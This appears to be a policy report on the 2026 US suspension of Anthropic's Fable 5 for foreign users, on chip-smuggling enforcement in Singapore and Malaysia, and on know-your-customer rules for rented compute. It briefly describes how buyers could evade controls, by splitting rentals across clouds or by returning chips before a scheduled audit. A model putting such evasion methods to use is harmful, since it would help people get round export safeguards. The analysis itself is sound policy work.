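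In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. But legal doubt gives foreign users little protection, since Anthropic complied within hours, before any court could rule.

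### What governments said

The loudest reactions came from Europe and Canada. Several likely candidates for the French presidency treated the order as proof that France needed its own AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported that Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions. The administration reportedly did not intend to grant any, even to its G7 allies.

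Singapore's calm reply was the clearest official answer from the three regions. Opposition member of parliament Kenneth Tiong asked how the country would secure access to frontier AI against further US restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept being. In a written reply on 7 July, the digital ministry said frontier models were helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses were a small proportion of demand (MDDI, 2026). It said Singapore would keep several providers and make the most of the models that remained available. The ministry didn't say how long a lag it would accept.

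Little other government reaction to the suspension is on record. Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 25 June that data sovereignty was crucial and included the country "making its own decisions on the use of AI", according to Bernama's *AI Nation* (2026). The minister was discussing Malaysia's general AI strategy, so the remark is weak evidence of a reaction to Washington. Emirati leaders were frustrated with the United States that summer, but over stalled chip exports and the war with Iran, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes. Waiting for American chips may have discouraged them from complaining about American models, but that is a guess. Coverage of the suspension concentrated on Europe and Canada, so it is unclear whether African governments did not react or their reactions went unreported.

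### Which measures would have kept a service running?

Suppose a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur used Fable 5, through an American cloud company, to look for security flaws in its patient-record software. Few real services can have depended on Fable 5 by 12 June, because it had been on sale for three days. The same order against a model in daily use would have had these effects:

| Measure | Does the service continue? | Capability lost |
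|---|---|---|
| Storing data locally | No | All the model's help, though the records are safe |
| Running the model in a Malaysian data centre | No, if the operator obeys US law | All of it |
| A contract with Anthropic for assured access | No | All of it |
| An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers | Yes | Some months of progress |
| A second foreign supplier | Yes, unless a similar order covers it | Little for most tasks |

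**Local data storage** fails because the order restricted the model, not the data. It would help only with recovery, since the hospital would have its records at hand for another model. It might also have kept the hospital from using Fable 5 on those records at all. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a safety measure that a strict localisation law could forbid.

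**A data centre on home soil** would not by itself have kept the models available either. The controls covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, according to the Commerce Secretary's withdrawal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. An American operator in Malaysia would have shut the model down. A Malaysian operator that held the weights could have kept it running, but only by breaking US law and risking its supply of chips and updates. Few developers would give their weights to a customer who might do that. The UAE is in a similar position, because although its companies have been able to host frontier models since July without the security conditions that Washington attached to earlier chip shipments, the Commerce Department could still send a developer another letter.

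**A contract for assured access** fails if only the company signs it, because Anthropic could not lawfully have kept its promise. The promise has to come from the government that can block delivery. The partial easing of 26 June shows what such a government promise might look like. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the Commerce Department listed approved organisations in an annex and dropped the licence requirement for them and their foreign employees. A hospital placed on such a list before the suspension would have kept its access. But Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American, and on 30 June it was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

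**A locally run open-weight model** would have kept working through the suspension, since the hospital would hold its own copy. How much capability a user would give up depends on the task. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts put Chinese open-weight models "only months behind" the best American ones. Kimi K2.7 also found the flaws in the Amazon report, so there was no gap on that task. The gap would be wider for a national cyber-defence team with access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The hospital would also need its own chips and engineers, and it would lose the developer's monitoring for misuse.

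**A second foreign supplier** would also have worked in June, and for most users an older model from the first supplier would have been enough, because Opus 4.8 stayed available. But two American suppliers are subject to the same government. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI, too, was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A European or Chinese supplier would spread that risk, but the hospital would then depend on a different foreign government. Switching also takes preparation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises checking data rules, customer commitments and test procedures before moving work to another model, and looking for tools that call the suspended model automatically.

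If Washington had barred foreigners from every American model, a foreign hospital could have relied only on an open-weight copy or a non-American supplier. Data localisation, the measure middle and smaller states have most often written into law, would have protected the hospital least.

### A safety power or a switch?

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, sees the suspension as a safety intervention that used the wrong legal tool. The US government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans, but it had no clear power to order that. Sanctions law requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and the president's 2 June order on testing new models was voluntary. Export control was the quickest option available, and it can only restrict foreigners. On this view, the restriction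 depended on nationality because of the statute, not because the government wanted to cut off allies, and European authorities would have felt pressure to act on a similar warning.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The objection is that the June order had neither outside assessment nor that protection. It also cut off a hospital's security team in Lyon but did not apply to an American criminal. Christakis's point that Americans also lost access holds only until 26 June, when American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

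The other reading is that one government can cut off everyone's access, whatever its motives. The US government reportedly gave Anthropic about ninety minutes' notice of its decision, and the two models became unavailable in every country the same evening. A health ministry planning a service for the next ten years has to allow for another such cutoff, even if it thinks this decision was right.

Christakis's reading gives states a reason to join safety rules when asked. If governments are going to stop dangerous releases, members of a common system could expect notice, evidence and a hearing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent US agency that would check urgent claims within 72 hours and publish written findings within 30 days. Its remedies would range from a software patch to temporary suspension. Allies would recognise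 one another's evaluations, starting with the ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Rasser would add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan because of their chip industries and AI skills, but no Gulf, Southeast Asian or African states.

The switch reading suggests caution about rules that favour closed, monitored models, because they increase the number of services that one letter can stop. It also exposes a conflict between continuity and safety. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so it remains available during an outage, but also if it turns out to be dangerous. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards alternatives that are inferior but better than nothing, and Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opening for cheap Chinese models. These are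 forecasts, and the suspension was probably too short to test them. If they are right, the order gave governments a reason to choose models that no developer monitors, including one that could do what had alarmed Washington.

Singapore has instead chosen to work more closely with the supplier. In October its digital ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic that includes technical exchanges to evaluate the company's models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The ministry will probably learn more about the risks of the models it uses, but the memorandum does not bind the US Commerce Department.

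## Do host states enforce export controls or resist them?

The United States needed no foreign help in the Fable suspension because Anthropic could switch its models off from San Francisco. But nobody can remotely switch off a server already in Johor. If its owner resells the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, American officials depend on Malaysian customs officers and police to notice. Singapore and Malaysia have both helped so far, but mostly by enforcing their own laws and only where they gave up little by doing so.

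### Why American officials need local help

The United States claims authority over an advanced chip wherever it goes, but its agents have no police powers abroad, so they cannot enter a Malaysian data centre, seize its servers or order the customs office to open its files. They need permission from the buyer and the host government to make a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are at their declared location. The check that BIS, the US export control bureau, made at the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

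Washington can refuse licences, blacklist foreign companies and prosecute people whom its courts can reach, all from a distance. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But each of these steps needs evidence, much of which is in foreign warehouses and company registers.

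Local law also limits enforcement. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a trader who ships chips to China with accurate paperwork may break American law without breaking Singapore's. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. In China, selling controlled American chips is legal. Police in the region therefore need a local offence before they can act, usually lying to a supplier or a customs officer.

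### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reports cited in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites reports that this made Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

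The most serious allegation for export controls is that many of the chips Megaspeed imported have disappeared. Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Resale to China would explain the gap, but so would chips in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not counted.

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). Even if the report is accurate, the arrangement may have been lawful, because US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

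Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, has also been accused of espionage. Two sources told Reuters that she was probably an intelligence asset who shared information, not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the wider press reports, and Beijing rejects them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that she left in August 2025.

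Two governments investigated Megaspeed separately. The US Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then made their visit and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating in February 2025 because they suspected several companies of making false declarations when buying servers. They learned of the American interest only on the day of the BIS visit, four months later. The police interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport. The servers had passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia without entering the local market, so the police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.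 They particularly wanted help from Supermicro, an American server maker, but it cooperated little. Singapore asked the US authorities to intervene in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September 2025, with limited results.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, so they issued a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Neither government has announced a finding that she or the company diverted chips. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

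Some of the delay may have been in Washington. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials in August 2025, according to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The Commerce and Justice Departments deny that the case stalled and describe its transfer to Justice as the normal next step.

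On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the legal basis as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The department did not assert that any diversion had happened. It will review licence applications with a presumption of denial, and the licence requirement covers all goods under US export rules, not only chips. Reuters identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted controlled chips and has promised to fight the listing.

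Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing probably had little effect on its supply of new chips. The listing matters more to the landlords, lenders and customers that were still dealing with the company.

### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud over server purchases, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In the first of these cases, prosecutors accused three men of misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would finally use the servers (Taipei Times, 2025). Singapore can therefore punish a buyer who evades US export controls by deceiving a supplier, without adopting the controls itself. This widens the reach of US controls, but only where the police can prove that somebody lied. A buyer who told the supplier the truth, or lied in another country,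 may escape punishment.

After the November 2026 rule, Singapore offered more help with enforcing export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could arrange American checks on companies in the city, and a week later he said it was seeking a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement" (reported by the journalist Wong, 2026, in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore also wants access to American technology in return, and on 17 November its digital minister and the US under secretary in charge of BIS agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singapore's users.

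The effect of Singapore's mechanism for US checks on AI chip use will depend on whether it covers billing and ownership records as well as data centres. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Most of the other chips sold through Singapore went straight from the factory to another country. Inspecting every data centre in Singapore would therefore reveal little about these sales, but billing and ownership records could reveal a great deal.

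### Malaysia's permits and warnings

In March 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and Malaysia's trade minister promised tighter rules, according to Fortune (2025). In July Malaysia began requiring a permit for AI chips from the United States to leave the country. The permit requirement was still in force in November 2026, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

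Malaysia's permit requirement is the clearest case of a host state extending American controls. An unauthorised shipment to China was previously a matter mainly for Washington, but it is now an offence in Malaysia too. Enforcement is hard because so many servers leave the country legitimately. Supermicro's Johor factory alone can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025).

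The permit requirement also covers only chips leaving Malaysia, so it does not stop foreign users from training models on chips inside the country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on rented Nvidia chips and take the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users, though the government has proposed a law to monitor the sector.

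Malaysian ministers were slow to suspect anything when the Megaspeed scandal broke. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but Singapore says it sought information from the countries that received the servers. Both accounts could be accurate if the police used informal channels, but those channels would then have worked poorly.

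Malaysia became more active once Washington had acted. On 18 November Johari said the government was asking American officials to clarify the licensing duties and the limits on serving third parties, and would pass the official requirements to all 117 approved data-centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Only 55 of the 117 are operating. On 24 November, within a day of the blacklisting, the trade ministry had the investment authority tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

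That advice goes further than the blacklist, which restricts the supply of goods and technology but does not generally stop a landlord from renting out floor space. It is still only advice, and it covers seven names, so it would not cover a new company with the same owners.

### Lenders reacted before the rule

By 13 November, three days before Washington announced the new rule, banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. Banking executives told Teoh they expected delays of up to six months. One said no lender would lend to a company once the United States began investigating it. The same week, YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors tried to guess its exposure to Megaspeed.

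Fear of losing a loan may restrain operators more than any Malaysian statute does, since a bank can require a project to name its customers before it lends. But a freeze on half of all deals must also stop projects with no link to diversion. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had not left but had become more selective, and that projects with many Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

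The official figures do not yet show what the American measures cost Malaysia. The government approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026 and 123.5 billion in the first nine months. That leaves about 28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of 48 billion a quarter in the first half. Approvals therefore seem to have slowed before the scandal began, although one large project can change a quarter's total substantially and the two totals may not cover exactly the same categories.

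### What Anwar accepted on 1 December

Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it would not accept a similar condition on companies from China or elsewhere, which must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. His remarks concern a different matter from the US chip export rule that some headlines on 1 December said Malaysia had agreed to.

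The November 2026 rule covers chips entering Malaysia and who may rent them there, and it applies whether or not Malaysia agrees. Anwar said Malaysia had concerns about the rule but neither endorsed nor rejected it. The condition he described probably comes from the trade talks with Washington, since he referred to "existing agreements".

His refusal has little effect on the controls for now. Malaysia could welcome a Chinese chip maker, but any advanced AI chips the company made there would probably still fall under US rules, because nearly every factory that makes such chips uses American technology. His statement matters in practice because it rules out Malaysia joining a general exclusion of Chinese companies, although the country will police the movement of American chips and drop blacklisted tenants. Investment from both the United States and China helps to explain this position. In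 the first nine months of 2026, American investors contributed about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors about 38 billion.

### Indonesia, Thailand and the UAE

There is little evidence on whether Indonesia and Thailand enforce or resist export controls. The blacklist includes a Thai Megaspeed company and PT Megaspeed International, which the Commerce Department listed under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry objected that the company did not operate there, and Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary. A supplier that checks its customers by name will still find the company, but officials planning an inspection need to know which government to contact.

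The UAE promised in advance to cut its AI ties with China and accepted security conditions in return for chips, and Washington has since dropped the licence requirement. The United States therefore has commitments from the UAE's government of a kind that Malaysia and Singapore have mostly avoided making. The arrangement also gives American officials fewer chances to check whether the UAE is keeping its commitments.

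### How many chips get through?

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every total is modeled from scattered evidence. The three best-known estimates are given in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
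| Epoch AI | up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and used press reports to estimate how many sellers there were in China and how much each sold. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS estimate to 2025.

Epoch AI also added up the cases in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted, discounted them for error, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from the sales method. Epoch AI ran thousands of random draws through both methods and combined the results.

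The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and roughly seven times the power of the 35,000 GB300 chips that Washington authorised for G42. But the method based on allegations depends heavily on two cases, and no court has ruled on either. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing GPUs add up to 111,000 more. Together they account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total of 282,000. If Megaspeed's missing GPUs were found in a warehouse, the allegation-based estimate would fall sharply, but the evidence of sales inside China would not change. The rough scale of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number.

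Trade statistics also suggest that servers may be smuggled from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Recording practices could also explain the gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the next stop, so a server that went from Johor to Shenzhen through Hong Kong would appear only in the Chinese figures. Most of the data also predates Malaysia's permit requirement. A gap as wide in the 2026 data would suggest that the requirement isn't working.

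Direct documentary proof of diversion is much scarcer. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments, worth only $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That figure is a minimum because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that capacity runs shopping sites and social media, but renting chips may well have given Chinese developers a large amount of computing power without any smuggling.

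### Pressure, Chinese chips and the next country

The order of events in Malaysia supports the theory that American pressure drives enforcement. Washington asked for monitoring in March 2025, and Malaysia introduced its permit requirement in July. Washington blacklisted seven companies in November 2026, and Malaysia issued its warning within a day. Singapore fits the theory less well. It says that its police began investigating without a request from any country, and that its motive was to protect its reputation as an honest trading hub. American scrutiny makes that reputation more valuable, so pressure may still matter there, but less directly.

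Pressure is unlikely to drive states to Chinese hardware in the next few years, as some claim it will, because supply is too limited. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei exported a quarter of its 2026 output, all foreign buyers together would receive less than 1 per cent of what Nvidia produces. Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia are the most likely to switch, since they already need a licence for American chips. If they did, US rules would no longer cover some of their machines, though Malaysian officials could still inspect the buildings.

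The evidence is better that enforcement in one country moves the business to another. A Chinese AI company had rented a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre's owner asked the client to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware. The November 2026 rule could have the same effect on a larger scale, because the five countries it names do not include India, and some of the shipments C4ADS traced went through there.

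A host state acting alone can therefore widen the controls within its borders without much changing the total flow. Tracing a server through three or four countries requires them to share records, and Washington has been reluctant to do so. By November 2026, Singapore's police had been asking for American help with Supermicro for 16 months.

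## Can compute know-your-customer rules work across borders?

Customer checks on rented compute can work across borders, but so far they work only because foreign operators need American chips. A data centre operator in Johor has to find out who owns its large customers or risk losing its supply of hardware. No international standard exists for these checks, and governments have not agreed on who may see the results.

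### Six steps borrowed from banking

American law has long required banks to verify a customer's identity, find the people who own or control it, monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim adapted this system to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their 2023 proposal, a company that rents out large amounts of compute would follow these steps:

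1. **Identify the customer**, including its directors, its tax number and its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it.
2. **Measure the compute the customer uses.** Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures.
3. **Compare the total with a threshold** high enough to leave ordinary customers alone.
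4. **Keep records** of the compute provided or refused.
5. **Report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile**, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern.
6. **Refuse or stop service** if the rules forbid it.

Steps 2 and 3 need only arithmetic. A customer that rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days uses, at their top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, at most

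1,000 × 90 × 24 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the compute used to train models like OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This customer would stay below it. The November 2026 rule counts chips instead, and 1,000 H100s exceed its limit on the first day. A limit on chips is easier to apply, but it covers many customers who will never train a frontier model.

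In their proposal, Egan and Heim argued against banning Chinese cloud customers outright. A seller cannot recall a chip, but a cloud operator can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any moment. They therefore preferred monitored access, with licences required only for organisations on the US blacklist. The Commerce Department has since chosen a stricter approach.

Such rules have also failed in banking. American regulators barely enforced the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then began splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A compute customer can likewise stay under a reporting limit by renting from several clouds, and US competition law may restrict how far rival cloud companies can compare customer lists to catch it.

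### What became of the American proposals

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*. The government would also have approved each company's identification programme in advance, and the plan included outside audits and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

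The Commerce Department's proposed rule rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI (Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. In March 2025 the policy database AGORA still listed the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*), and no final rule appears to have followed.

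Even a final rule would have missed much of the compute in Southeast Asia. It would have covered Amazon's cloud region in Thailand, but not a Malaysian company like YTL that buys its own chips and rents them out under its own name.

The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. This would give BIS's power over cloud access a firmer legal basis, but BIS would still have to write any rule requiring customer checks.

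The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips. Its sponsors want it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a set of chip measures for that bill for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed, so the act may soon become law.

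The draft allows several ways to check a chip's location, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself. The last method times how long the chip takes to answer a server. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a signal from a server next to Johor needs at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the chip is still in Johor, its reply can arrive in one or two milliseconds. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may be due to network congestion.

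The US semiconductor industry's trade association called chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's March version calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner who knows the date could bring missing chips back for the day.

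Location checks cannot replace customer checks. If a Shenzhen company rented a server in Johor, the server would pass every location test because it would still be in Johor.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 cloud proposal | American clouds and their foreign resellers | Identity of foreign customers; training of large models | Not finalised |
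| Remote Access Security Act | BIS, which would gain licensing powers | Remote use of controlled items | Passed the House; not law |
| Chip Security Act | Mainly chip exporters | Location of the chips | Proposed for the defence bill |
| November 2026 rule | Exporters and data centre operators in any country | Large customers with parent companies in China or other embargoed countries | In force |

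### A duty without a procedure

Under the November 2026 rule, the only one of the four in force, BIS requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether they are directly or indirectly owned from the embargoed countries. The rule does not set up an identification programme like the one proposed in 2024. Companies are under pressure to check because failing to ask is no defence under the rule's knowledge test.

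The United States has also made customer checks a condition of receiving chips. In 2024 BIS created an approval scheme for foreign data centres that could require detailed information about their customers and a promise from the host government to keep the technology secure (Export Compliance Daily (2024)). The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

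This method reaches further than the 2024 proposal because it depends on who supplies the chips, not on where the cloud company is based. YTL has no American parent, but it needs Nvidia's next generation of hardware, and the threat of losing that supply probably worries it more than a fine would. The method does not reach data centres built on Chinese chips.

### A Johor operator and a Singapore customer

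Suppose a Malaysian operator in Johor rents four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system to a Singapore company. The racks hold 288 chips with a combined TPP of 17.3 million, which exceeds the rule's limit of 12 million. The Singapore company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a parent in Shenzhen.

Singapore's company register lists the Cayman shareholder, but Cayman's ownership records are not open to everyone, so the operator cannot trace ownership further through public records. It has to ask the customer for a chart of its corporate group and its audited accounts, which normally name the ultimate parent. It also has to ask whether the customer will resell the compute, since the rule covers indirect access too.

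A bank looks for people who own a quarter of the customer or control it, while the American rule depends mainly on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. An entrepreneur who left Shenzhen and now runs an independent company from Singapore might therefore fall outside the licence requirement, but the operator would still have to look for signs that somebody in China controls the business.

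Once the operator has found the Shenzhen parent, it can apply for a licence. If the customer is new, the operator must wait for approval before providing all four racks. It can instead limit the customer to two racks, which stay under the threshold if the operator has no other such customers. Or it can show that the customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, which the rule exempts.

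Malaysian privacy law does not prevent most of this. The customer's name, registration number, parent company and chip count are company information, not personal data. Directors' names, passport copies and home addresses are personal data, so the operator should obtain consent to collect them and send them abroad. Malaysia allows such transfers with safeguards. A confidentiality clause may be the bigger obstacle, but the operator can avoid it by including a right to inform regulators in the original contract.

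The harder legal barrier is China's Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law does not obviously cover a corporate group chart sent to a Malaysian landlord. But the Chinese parent company may refuse to send one if it expects the chart to end up in a US licence application.

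If the customer won't say who owns it, the operator should refuse the contract or keep it well below the threshold. An operator that goes ahead and turns out to be serving a Shenzhen company risks penalties, blacklisting and the loss of future chips, though it would probably face no penalty under Malaysian law.

### Sovereign and encrypted clouds

Know-your-customer rules are more likely to conflict with data law in countries where that law is stricter or the customers are more sensitive. Kenya's rules treat the names and passport details of a customer's directors as personal data and set conditions for sending them abroad. In Vietnam, a ministry could decide that a list of the government bodies renting chips from a national cloud company is important data and restrict its export. An American supplier that asked for the full customer list would then be asking the cloud company to break local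 law.

The operator could still give a narrower answer. The November 2026 rule requires it to show that no customer with a parent company in an embargoed country gets more than the permitted compute, and the operator can say so without naming any ministry.

Encryption need not stop operators from applying the American rule's threshold, which is set as a number of chips. In "confidential computing", the hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted even while processing them, so the operator cannot read the data or see the model, but the operator still knows how many chips it has rented out.

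Encryption matters for the recommender-system exemption because the exemption depends on what the chips are doing. Egan and Heim suggest that operators can learn something from the type of cluster, the connections between chips and the hours used. These signs can help to tell training from everyday use of a finished model, but they would hardly distinguish a system that ranks videos from one that answers questions, as both handle a steady stream of small requests. If ByteDance claimed the exemption for an encrypted cluster in Thailand, the operator would have to trust the company or bring in an auditor.

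A sovereign cloud creates a different gap when a local company runs it on American software. The American supplier may never learn who the customers are, and a reporting law that applies only to American cloud companies would then miss them. The local operator knows who they are, and the host government is best placed to demand that information.

### Ways to share less data

A host government could require operators to keep ownership records and answer foreign requests about named companies. Banking already has a network for this, the Egmont Group, through which 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. The records would stay under local law, which should satisfy most localisation rules. The system would only be as fast as the slower government, and Singapore's long wait for American help with Supermicro suggests that the host will not always be the slower one.

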